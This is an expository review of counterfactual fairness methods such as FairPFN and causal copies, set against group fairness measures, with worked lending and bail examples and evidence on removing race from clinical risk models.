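In *FairPFN* (2025), Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues try to achieve counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, without requiring a causal graph from the user. According to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), FairPFN builds on TabPFN, a tabular foundation model trained on millions of artificial tables.

FairPFN's training repeats the following steps for about 1.5 million artificial causal systems:

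1. Generate a random causal system in which a two-valued protected attribute can affect the features and the outcome.
2. Draw a biased table from it.
3. Cut every arrow leaving the protected attribute and calculate the outcome again. This is the fair outcome.
4. Show the network the biased table, and train it to predict the fair outcomes of further people from their biased features.

The network learns to predict, from a biased table alone, what the outcomes would have been without the effects of the protected attribute. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

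Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 new artificial datasets with known true effects. In 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, although some competitors had access to the true causal system. The average effect of the protected attribute on FairPFN's predictions generally stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The larger errors came mostly from datasets with fewer than 250 rows.

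In the law school and Adult datasets, with race as the protected attribute, changing race and its assumed effects changed the average prediction by less than 0.01. AUC stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Individual predictions changed by less than 0.05 for law students. For Adult, the average change was 0.01, but the paper gives the largest change as 0.2 in one place and 0.75 in another, so a few people may have had very different predictions. These figures are only as reliable as the causal graphs the researchers assumed.

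FairPFN handles one binary protected attribute at a time. It behaves like an ordinary classifier if the dataset has several protected attributes or if something else in the data affects the protected attribute. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions became more closely related to sex.

A simpler baseline in the same study did very well. It trains an ordinary model on the original data, then averages its predictions for each new person and that person's causal copy. In the numerical example, the original model scores a person X + 2A = 4A + u and the copy 4(1 − A) + u. The average is u + 2, the same score a model gives when trained on causal copies with race as an input. This baseline had lower error than Kusner and colleagues' approach on the artificial data, perhaps because the model could use all the recorded features. But it needs a good causal copy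 of every new applicant, and the researchers could supply perfect copies because the data were artificial.

### Whether a copy should keep its label

The results for causal copies in the numerical example depend on keeping the original label. The person in group 1 with u = 1 has X = 3 and Y = 5. The copy has X = 1 and keeps Y = 5, although the lender's old rule would have given it Y = 1.

Using 1 as the copy's label would be consistent, since the third step recomputes everything that depends on race, but the copies would then add more examples of the bias. Every row in the enlarged table would follow the old rule, Y = X + 2A, and a model with race as an input would learn that rule again, with the full group difference of 4.

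Keeping the label at 5 means assuming that the lender should have treated both versions alike. That is a reasonable correction if the label is a decision, but if it is an event, such as repayment, the copied label can be false. Suppose low pay, caused by discrimination, makes some Black borrowers default. The Black copy of a white borrower who repaid has a lower income but is still labeled as having repaid, although many real borrowers in that position would have defaulted. In the numerical example, the resulting model predicts an average of 2 for both groups, while the true averages are 0 and 4.

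Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that even a correct record of who defaults is an unfair basis for lending if race affects default through circumstances outside people's control, such as a prejudiced employer. Lenders who need to know how many loans will fail may disagree, as may borrowers who get loans they cannot repay.

A third option is to recompute the label without the parts of race's effect that seem unfair. Leaving out only the direct bonus in the example produces the model X + 1, as train then mask does. Leaving out the effect on X as well produces a multiple of the fair outcome FairPFN trains on, which depends only on u. Someone has to choose which effects to leave out, and that choice affects the final model more than the method of making the copies does.

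### Different causal models for the same data

Suppose u is symmetric around 0, so that u and −u are equally likely. Then the rule for group 1 could be X = 2 + u or X = 2 − u, and both would produce the same data. Under the first rule, a person with X = 3 has u = 1 and gets a copy with X = 1. Under the second, the same person has u = −1 and gets a copy with X = −1. No amount of data on X, Y and race could show which copy is right.

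Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not show which set is correct. Each method for making copies therefore adds an assumption. Fairadapt assumes that people would keep their rank, while optimal transport assumes that they would change as little as possible. Both assumptions are sensible defaults, and they agree in simple cases.

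The arrows in the causal graph can also be uncertain. If the groups differ in X because of something that race does not affect, changing a person's race should not change X. The correct causal copy is then the flipped copy, which leaves a group difference of 3 in the example instead of 0. Researchers disagree about the arrows even for much-studied data. For the law school data, Kusner and colleagues use one graph, and Robertson and colleagues use another that adds arrows from earlier grades to the entrance exam and from the exam to first-year grades.

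As a precaution, analysts can make copies under several plausible graphs and see whether the predictions change. Kusner and colleagues point to a related method that enforces approximate fairness under several causal models at once. FairPFN instead averages over many possible explanations, so it doesn't rely on a single graph. However, the weight it gives each explanation depends partly on which artificial systems its developers chose to generate, and those systems may not resemble any real society.

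### Whether race can be changed while a person stays the same

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that no causal graph could be right, because race cannot be switched while the rest of a person stays fixed. On her account, race is a social category made up of the meanings and relations that a society attaches to it. Reducing it to a trait that one could imagine changing on its own, such as skin colour, leaves out what makes racial discrimination wrong.

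Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A graph with an arrow from sex to occupation treats occupation as a separate effect of sex, but expectations about work are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. If the same is true of race and neighbourhood in a segregated city, the equation X = 2A + u divides a person into a racial part and a remainder that may not exist. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart similarly argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that social categories often cannot be manipulated in the way counterfactuals require, and that counterfactual methods can mislead when the stakes are high.

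Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this by treating "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, such as a different name, a different school or a different reception by employers. Each change may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. They also cite experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which seem to show race acting as a cause, and they think denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive.

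The name experiments are good evidence that employers respond to perceived race. But they keep the rest of the application the same, as a flipped copy does. They give much less support to a causal copy, which requires an estimate of the education and income the applicant would have had as a lifelong member of another group. The shorthand reply is stronger, but it requires the researcher to list the specific changes, and different lists would produce different copies.

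One can also use causal copies without claiming that they show what would have happened if an applicant's race were different. Black and colleagues take this position when they compare a woman with a similarly placed man and leave causation open. A causal copy then expresses a judgement about which applicants a lender ought to treat alike, such as a Black applicant at the 84th percentile of income for his group and a white applicant at the 84th percentile for his. That judgement doesn't depend on who the Black applicant would have been if he were white, but it does need a moral defence, and Kohler-Hausmann would probably say that it always did.

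## Whether treating copies alike makes group outcomes equal

Treating copies alike does not always make group outcomes equal. In the numerical example, where race adds 2 to a feature X, a model trained on causal copies gave each person and their copy the same score, and the groups' average scores were also equal. But the postcode rule from the first section does not use race, so it makes the same decision for every applicant and their flipped copy, and it still approves 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black ones.

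*CAFP* (2026) proves that averaging a model's predictions over both values of a protected attribute gives exact demographic parity if the attribute is independent of all other features and the groups are equal in size. The groups don't need to be equal in size, because the average depends only on the other features. Independence means that no other feature can be a proxy for the attribute. Causal copies are more likely to close the gap between groups, because they also change the proxies that race affects.

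### From equal copies to equal groups

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that for causal copies the two standards nearly coincide. Their argument from equal copies to equal groups has five steps, with U for the traits that nobody has recorded:

1. Assume that U is independent of race. By definition, race does not cause U, and in the causal models Rosenblatt and Witter know of, nothing causes race.
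2. Take a counterfactually fair model. Its prediction for a Black person has the same distribution as its prediction for that person's white copy.
3. Average over all Black people. Their predictions, taken together, have the same distribution as those of their white copies.
4. The copies have the same U as the Black people they came from. By step 1, real white people have that distribution of U too, so the copies and real white people get the same distribution of predictions.
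5. Black and white people therefore get the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity.

The whole argument depends on step 1. Rosenblatt and Witter also defend this step on moral grounds, arguing that a measure of worthiness that differed by race would be suspect. But U can include anything that race does not affect, such as age, and racial groups can differ in age without either group being less worthy.

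If step 1 does hold, a model with a group gap is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives the same implication for the Berkeley case, assuming no confounding. Women's lower overall admission rate then violates counterfactual fairness, because the basic definition counts the effect of sex on choice of department as unfair.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, show that, under their assumptions, all truly counterfactually fair models satisfy demographic parity only if, within the sample, group membership is unrelated to the features people would have had in each group. They give the example of law school applicants with a disability that halves their study time. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, so among applicants the disability would be associated with a higher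 U, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

### From equal groups back to equal copies

Rosenblatt and Witter's argument in the other direction starts with any model that satisfies demographic parity. They call its prediction U and define a new model that returns U. Because U is independent of race and does not change when someone's race is changed, the new model meets the formal definition of counterfactual fairness.

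The adjusted rule from the first section shows what is wrong with this. It has no group gap, so the construction applies and turns "gets a loan" into a personal trait that applicant 9 has and applicant 5 lacks, although the two differ only in race. Rosenblatt and Witter call the causal model trivial. They also acknowledge an earlier proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance.

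Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original counterfactual fairness paper, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a computed number a trait does not show what would have happened to anyone. He gives a counterexample. Suppose X follows a bell curve in each group, and a model scores people by how many standard deviations their X is above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

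Whether a person's copy gets the same score depends on ρ, the correlation between the X a person would have in one group and the X they would have in the other. If a person scores 1 and ρ is 1, the copy also scores 1. If ρ is 0.5, the copy scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If ρ is −1, the copy scores −1, as under the earlier rule X = 2 − u. Again, no data could show which value of ρ is right.

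Silva accepts the five-step argument only for the simplest causal diagram, in which nothing links race to U and the prediction uses only U. Demographic parity may not follow if the prediction also uses features that come before race in the diagram, or if the analyst allows some effects of race, such as its effect on the choice of department.

Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment fits Silva's view better than theirs. On the law school data, they compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with a simple rescaling that moves each student's score to the same rank in the overall distribution. The rescaling and the "inferred knowledge" model both showed no detectable difference between four groups defined by race and sex. The rescaling was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.92 against 0.94. But the two methods ranked the same 40 Black men very differently. That surprised Rosenblatt and Witter,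 though demographic parity constrains only the distribution of scores and leaves open who gets which one. (Silva adds that the data are noisy enough to make any such ranking unstable.)

### Three ways the data can arise

Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that counterfactual fairness can match group measures other than demographic parity. A counterfactually fair model uses only features that race does not affect, so which measure it matches depends on how those features and race are connected in the data.

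In the case of measurement error, Z affects a person's true behaviour, which in turn affects the recorded label. Race also affects the recorded label directly. In a COMPAS-style example, race affects whether police report a crime and prosecutors pursue it, but not whether anyone commits it. Z and race both influence the label, but that alone does not make them correlated, so a model based on Z satisfies demographic parity.

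With selection on the label, Z is linked to the label, and both the label and the protected attribute affect whether a person appears in the dataset. Anthis and Veitch give the example of laboratory tests, which sick people and people of higher socioeconomic status are more likely to have. If poorer patients get tested only when they are clearly ill, they will be sicker than the richer patients in the data. Z is then connected to status only through illness, so the connection disappears among people with the same true diagnosis, which gives equalized odds.

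With selection on predictors, Z affects the label, and both Z and race affect who is in the dataset. For example, a bank's customers might choose it partly because of their finances and partly for reasons related to race. Z and race are then correlated among its customers, so treating copies alike guarantees neither demographic parity nor equalized odds. But once Z is known, race doesn't help predict repayment. The fairness measure that fits this case is calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to be equally likely to have a positive label, whatever their group. Well-estimated probabilities meet this requirement, but yes-or-no decisions can fail it because one group's approved applicants may clear the threshold by more than the other's.

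Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing in the diagram causes race and that, within each racial group, only Z carries information about the label. They also need faithfulness, the assumption that no two effects cancel exactly, to infer counterfactual fairness from a group measure. This assumption is hard to justify for a model trained to shrink a group gap. For example, the adjusted rule satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds only because its bonus for Black applicants cancels the effect of postcode.

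They tested the theory on Adult by assigning an invented protected attribute to half of the people. To give the attribute an effect on a feature, they set the race column to "Other" for 80% of that half. They then created each kind of bias in turn and averaged a model's predictions over the invented attribute, as Grabowicz and colleagues do with race. The table shows the remaining difference between the groups on each measure.

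| Bias added | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each row, the only measure close to zero is the one the theory predicts. With measurement error, averaging also improved accuracy on unbiased data, to 82.0% from 81.1% for a model without the attribute. It made almost no difference with either kind of selection. The researchers built the data to match their diagrams, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence about which diagram fits a real dataset. COMPAS may combine several, because it contains only people the police arrested and records later arrests imperfectly.

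### Photographs edited to change sex

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found a case where treating copies alike did not remove the group disparity. They used an image generator to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. Human annotators discarded poor edits, leaving 230 images from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The classifiers predicted blond hair on CelebA and smiling on LFW.

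The flip rate here is the share of predictions that change when the photograph is edited. The equalized-odds gap is the largest percentage-point difference between the sexes in predictions for people with the same true label.

| Training | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap | LFW flip rate | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Edited copies added | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
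| Copies paired | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Copies paired, with a teacher | 4.4% | 13.2 | 7.9% | 1.9 |

Pairing, which penalises any difference between the network's outputs for a photograph and its copy, cut the CelebA flip rate by three quarters, but the gap did not shrink. The measured increase in the gap is within the variation between training runs, so the results do not show that pairing widened it.

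Jung and colleagues blame the remaining gap between groups on a third attribute that is correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. The edits change features like the jawline and facial hair but not hair length, so a network can treat both versions alike while relying on hair length. They prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's equalized-odds gap can be no larger than its sensitivity to the third attribute, though a sensitive classifier may still have a small gap.

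To test the explanation, they edited hair length in 160 photographs, which changed 15% of the ordinary network's predictions and 20% of the paired network's. They suspect that a network trained to ignore one easy cue relies more on another. A test with artificial marks on images supports this. As the mark for the third attribute became more correlated with the mark for sex, pairing kept the flip rate low, but the gap grew.

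Their remedy trains a network to match the average of an ordinary "teacher" network's internal representations of the two photographs. This sharply reduced the gap but lowered accuracy on CelebA by 2.5 percentage points. A copy that also changed hair length would have exposed the problem, but whether the copy should change hair length is debatable. Jung and colleagues define sex by bodily traits, while on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, conventions about hair are part of what sex means socially.

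### The same structure in a table

Jung and colleagues think tables are less prone to this problem because a recorded race or sex is usually fixed and not caused by other columns. But a column can be correlated with race without causing it, through shared history or how people came to be included in the dataset.

In COMPAS, for example, changing a defendant's race would not change their age, so a causal copy keeps it, but white and non-white defendants differ in age. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates that the outcome rate among white defendants is 2.6 percentage points lower than it would be if every defendant were white. Age accounts for about 85% of that difference. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives birthplace a similar role in its recidivism example.

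Researchers call such differences spurious, but they can still result from discrimination. If police stop young Black people more often than young white people, Black defendants will be younger on average because of policing. A causal copy of one defendant would still have the same age, so comparing the defendant with the copy would miss that discrimination.

### Where the two aims conflict

Treating a person and their copy alike is a special case of individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review methods that pursue both this and group fairness, and give a simple argument for why the two conflict. Suppose a finished model's scores differ between groups, and a lender adjusts them to achieve demographic parity. Adjusting by score alone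 would generally leave a difference, so the lender has to use race too. Two people with identical features and scores then get different results because of their race.

This argument applies to adjusting a finished model's scores, but a new model may avoid the conflict by using different features. Among the ten loan applicants, lending to everyone in savings bands 3 and 4 approves three of the five people in each group. Changing an applicant's race would not change any decision, and every prediction is correct. The review reports that the two aims are incompatible "except in trivial cases", but this case is trivial only in that the groups happen to have similar savings.

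Suppose a model's scores can differ by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's features, which is a form of individual fairness. If one can pair the members of two equally large groups so that partners are on average a distance d apart, the groups' average scores differ by at most L × d. Individual fairness therefore limits the gap between groups more tightly when their features are similar. Greater separation between the groups increases d and weakens the limit, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues list well-separated groups as a favourable case.

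Counterfactual augmentation has also been described as a way to both treat copies alike and make group outcomes equal. Flipped copies achieve both only if the remaining features do not separate the groups. The review includes dissenting work that attributes some apparent conflicts to biased data or to how people apply the measures.

### Equal treatment of every copy, with a gap of 30 points

Suppose a court is deciding which of a county's 100 white and 100 Black defendants to release before trial. The Black defendants are younger on average because of recent migration. Younger people have two more prior arrests than older people, and biased policing adds one arrest to every Black defendant's record. The court's model subtracts that extra arrest, and the court releases anyone with one or no arrests left.

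| Defendants | Number | Arrests | Causal copy's arrests | Corrected arrests, both | Decision, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, older | 70 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Release |
| White, younger | 30 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Detention |
| Black, older | 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Release |
| Black, younger | 60 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Detention |

All 200 defendants get the same decision as their causal copies. Without the correction, the court would release 70% of white defendants and no Black defendants. With it, the court releases 70% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, a gap of 0.30. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) divides a group gap into the causal effect of race and a spurious part. Here the causal effect is zero and the whole gap comes from age, even though the model has no age column.

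Suppose that 90% of older defendants and 60% of younger ones would appear for trial, regardless of race. Among those who would appear, the court releases 63 of 81 white defendants (78%) and 36 of 72 Black defendants (50%), so equalized odds fails too. Calibration holds because in both groups 90% of the released and 60% of the detained would appear. Anthis and Veitch's reasoning predicts this pattern when race and the outcome are connected only through something race does not affect.

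To raise the Black release rate to 70% while still detaining every younger white defendant, the court would have to release 30 younger Black defendants whose white copies would stay in jail.

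## Biased labels, missing race data and predictions that need race

In the last example, the court knew who would appear for trial. Training tables often record a less direct measure of the outcome, such as arrests instead of crimes. Systematic error in these labels is called label bias. Shuffling race and adding copies with race flipped both leave the labels unchanged, so the error remains.

### Biased labels that enter the table twice

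In the earlier example of eight loan decisions, full copying duplicated a doubtful refusal in savings band 3 and left everyone in that band with a best score of 0.5. If both of the band's applicants would have repaid, the right score is 1, and copying has spread the lender's mistake evenly over the two races without correcting it.

Label bias that works through a proxy is spread unevenly. Suppose 200 people leave prison and 40% of them reoffend, with the same rate for every race and in every part of the city. The police catch everyone who reoffends in the south but only half of those who reoffend in the north.

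| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 90 | 10 |
| Black people | 10 | 90 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| Arrested again | 20 | 40 |
| Rows after full copying | 200 | 200 |
| Rows with an arrest | 40 | 80 |
| Reoffenders' rows with no arrest | 40 | 0 |

Copying leaves the arrest rate at 20% in the north and 40% in the south for both races. A model that flags everyone with a score above 0.3 would flag the whole south, which is 90 of the 100 Black people and 10 of the 100 white people. The 20 northerners who escaped arrest now have 40 rows with the wrong label.

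Ordinary testing would miss the problem, because the test labels come from the same police. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which the predictions stayed calibrated to the biased labels but moved further from the true labels as the bias increased.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared label bias with other defects on five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's training labels from favourable to unfavourable, removed some of the group's rows, or varied the strength of the proxies, then tested the models on unaltered data. Label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm than having few rows from the group. This fits the example above, where the biased labels hurt Black people only because the model can use where they live.

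Sometimes the remedy is to remove the feature that carries the bias. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests that includes neighbourhood as a feature therefore gives that person a higher score, even though they may be less likely to offend.

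Their rule applies when the model's prediction is linear in the feature in question. Leaving the feature out reduces the squared error in predicting the true outcome if, among people whose other features are the same, the feature is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. The rule can also favour removing race. If heavier policing gives Black people more arrests per offence, race may be correlated with arrests in one direction and with offending in the other. Shuffling race would then improve the model, although the neighbourhood column could still cause the same error.

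This is difficult because nobody observes the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real rearrest records for 25,918 people arrested for felonies, but they had to simulate the offences. Whether to include location depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affects offending.

### The case for removing race from clinical formulas

The best evidence on removing race from a model comes from medicine, where some results support removing it and others support keeping it. The strongest case for removal comes from kidney disease. Doctors use a blood test and a few personal details, which for years included race, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026), a formula published in 1999 raised Black patients' estimates by 21%, on the unsupported assumption that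 they have more muscle. Later versions raised them by 16% or 8%.

A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment delayed care. Patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. With a 21% adjustment, a Black patient would reach 20 only when the unadjusted estimate had fallen to 16.5.

The US transplant network prohibited race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023, under OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, Black candidates could also recover waiting time they had lost because of these estimates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 of them gained a median of 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports an associated increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.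 These figures mainly measure the effect of returning lost time, rather than the effect of changing the formula. But at the centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 eligible candidates got time back, and 104 had no suitable laboratory results on file.

Other formulas have caused similar harm. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculator that discouraged Black and Hispanic women from attempting a vaginal birth after a caesarean by predicting lower success rates for them. A growing number of specialties have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for race-free kidney estimates in medication decisions too (National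 Kidney Foundation, 2026).

### Cancer models that work worse without race

The race term in the kidney formula kept Black patients from care, but in a cancer model, a race term that raises a patient's estimated risk can lead to more screening. The next four studies compare models with and without race. None of the researchers shuffled race or added copies of records with race changed, but shuffling race amounts to removing it, because the best predictor is the same in both cases.

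In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race from a model that helps decide how often women should have mammograms. Their data covered 931,186 women. Among Black women screened every year, the model without race predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred. It classed 48% of Black women's advanced cancers as intermediate or high risk, down from 75% with race included. For Asian women, it predicted 28% more cancers than occurred.

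The model with race matched the observed number of cancers in every group exactly, but a regression with a term for each race does this automatically on the data used to fit it. The race term did little to identify which Black women would get cancer, as the AUC among them was 0.653 with race and 0.656 without it. The model with race found more cancers because it put 59% of all Black women in the higher-risk categories, compared with 24% without race. More Black women who would never develop advanced cancer would therefore face extra tests.

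Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history, a feature that may be less reliable for Black patients. They predicted colorectal cancer over ten years for 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know, although they had more cancer. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* also describes significant differences in family history records by race, ethnicity and language among 522,105 primary care patients.

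A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for white participants but only by 1.02 for Black participants. The model without race used 1.26 for everyone. Including race raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, but it changed who would get priority for screening. Black people made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half when the model included race and 66.1% when it didn't.

Unreliable family histories probably explain little of that shift. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. If Black participants really had as much family history as white participants, about 3% of those without a recorded history would have an unrecorded one. That would raise the group's average risk by roughly 2%, far less than 38%. Zink and colleagues point to other likely causes, such as unequal access to screening and care.

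In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They flagged anyone with at least a 5% predicted risk of recurrence within three years. The table compares their model that left out race with one that included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Net benefit counts detected recurrences and subtracts a small penalty for false alarms.

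| Group | Missed recurrences, without → with race | False alarms, without → with race | Net benefit, without → with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that omitting race may worsen predictions for minority patients. The overall share of missed recurrences barely changed (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it), so adding race mostly shifted the misses from minority patients to white patients. For Black patients, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.0%, but they had only about 76 recurrences, so the difference is roughly one patient. Their net benefit was higher without race. The clearest gain for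 Black patients was in calibration. The model without race underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimated it for low-risk ones, and including race largely corrected this.

Race can also both raise and lower the same person's estimated benefit within one model. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, examined a tool that estimates how many days of life a person would gain from lung screening. In this model, with other features equal, African American people have a 48% higher hazard of dying from lung cancer, which increases the estimated benefit of screening, and a 22% higher hazard of dying from any cause, which reduces it. Removing race from both parts of the model cut African American eligibility by 39%, while Hispanic eligibility rose by 108% and Asian American eligibility by 73%.

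Landy and colleagues then tried a flip at prediction time. They kept race in the model, recalculated each minority patient's life expectancy as if the patient were white, and used whichever version gave the larger benefit. Eligibility among African Americans rose by 13%, and nobody lost eligibility. The flip changes only the life expectancy calculation, where being Black counts against a patient. Eligibility still depends on race, and the study measured who would qualify for screening but not whether screening would save their lives.

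Race does not always improve predictions much. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a feature-selection procedure left race out. When the researchers put it back, its odds ratio was 1.08, well within the range of chance. Removing race can also reduce disparities less than other methods do. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, reviewed 12 studies, one of which compared removing race with reweighing the training data and found that reweighing reduced the disparities more.

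A developer therefore needs to know whether people with higher scores are given help or denied it, and how far to trust the label. A cancer diagnosis is a better label than an arrest, but people who rarely see a doctor can still have undiagnosed cancer.

### Wrong, missing and estimated race

Were and colleagues report that US administrative databases more often list the wrong race for non-white patients, and that the share of missing entries can vary widely between groups. How much these problems matter depends on the method.

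Errors in recorded race do not affect what shuffling or full copying achieves, because shuffling discards each person's entry and full copying includes everyone once as each race, regardless of which was recorded. A developer with no race data can get the same result by training without a race column.

Selective copying can stop too early when race entries are wrong. In the earlier example, without postcodes, the lender approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If race is recorded correctly, switching it moves every applicant's score across the 0.5 threshold, so the loop copies everyone. If 30% of the race entries are wrong at random, the model's scores are 0.68 for people recorded as white and 0.52 for people recorded as Black. Both scores are above the threshold, so the loop adds no copies and the model continues to use race.

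Train then mask needs accurate race entries because it relies on the model to separate the effect of race from that of other features. In the earlier numerical example, it left a group difference of 2, compared with 3 for shuffling. If a tenth of the race entries were wrong at random, it would leave about 2.5, losing half its advantage. Wrong entries can also make causal copies change a feature in the wrong direction. A person in group 1 with X = 3 should get a copy with X = 1, but if the table puts that person in group 0, the copy has X = 5. Methods that draw a substitute race within each outcome would equalise predictions between the recorded groups, which may not be the real ones.

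If software treats a blank race entry as another category and shuffles only the filled entries, the model can still learn from the blanks when people who leave the question blank tend to have worse outcomes. Deleting their rows is no safer, because it can change the dataset's racial makeup. If Black people are 20% of a dataset, and race is missing for 30% of them but only 10% of everyone else, deletion reduces their share to 16%.

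Random errors also hide disparities. With two groups of equal size and a tenth of the entries wrong, a real group gap of 0.20 looks like 0.16. Guessing race from other columns can distort the gap in either direction. In the earlier postcode example, 90% of northerners were white and 90% of southerners were Black. An auditor who assumed that all northerners were white and all southerners Black would get these results:

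| Decisions | Real group gap | Gap with race guessed from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's past decisions, which ignored postcode | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| The model after shuffling, which relies on postcode | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Guessing race from postcode understates discrimination based on race itself and overstates a disparity that comes from the postcode. Auditors often estimate race from surname and address together, which is usually more accurate, but the same problem can arise whenever the model also relies on the information behind the estimate.

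### Legal limits on holding race data

US lenders often have to guess an applicant's race because Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, generally forbids them to ask. The main exception is that they must request it, for monitoring purposes, when someone applies for a mortgage to buy or refinance a main home. Lenders may also collect it to test their own compliance. Having the data does not permit a lender to use it in a credit decision, so even a mortgage lender with complete records could not freely adopt a model that uses race to score applicants.

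In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a narrow permission for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. They may process such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

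### Small groups

Adding race-flipped copies can make a small group look large. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) uses hospital records of people with diabetes, with 76,099 from white patients, 19,210 from African American patients, 2,037 from Hispanic patients and 641 from Asian patients. If every record were copied under each of the other races, each group would have 97,987 rows, but only about one in 150 of the rows marked Asian would come from an Asian patient.

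The other rows would describe how features relate to readmission in everyone else. This does no harm if the relationship is the same in every group. If it differs, as it did for family history and cancer, a model trained on the copies learns one average relationship, influenced most by the largest group. Were and colleagues warn that rebalancing can also lead a model to overfit.

Another approach is to generate new records for the small group. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, trained a network on the records of 7,535 intensive-care patients and used it to generate synthetic records of Black patients and, separately, of female patients. Unlike flipped copies, these records contained new combinations of features, and none was identical to a real record. Marchesi and colleagues report that adding them made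 predictions fairer for both groups.

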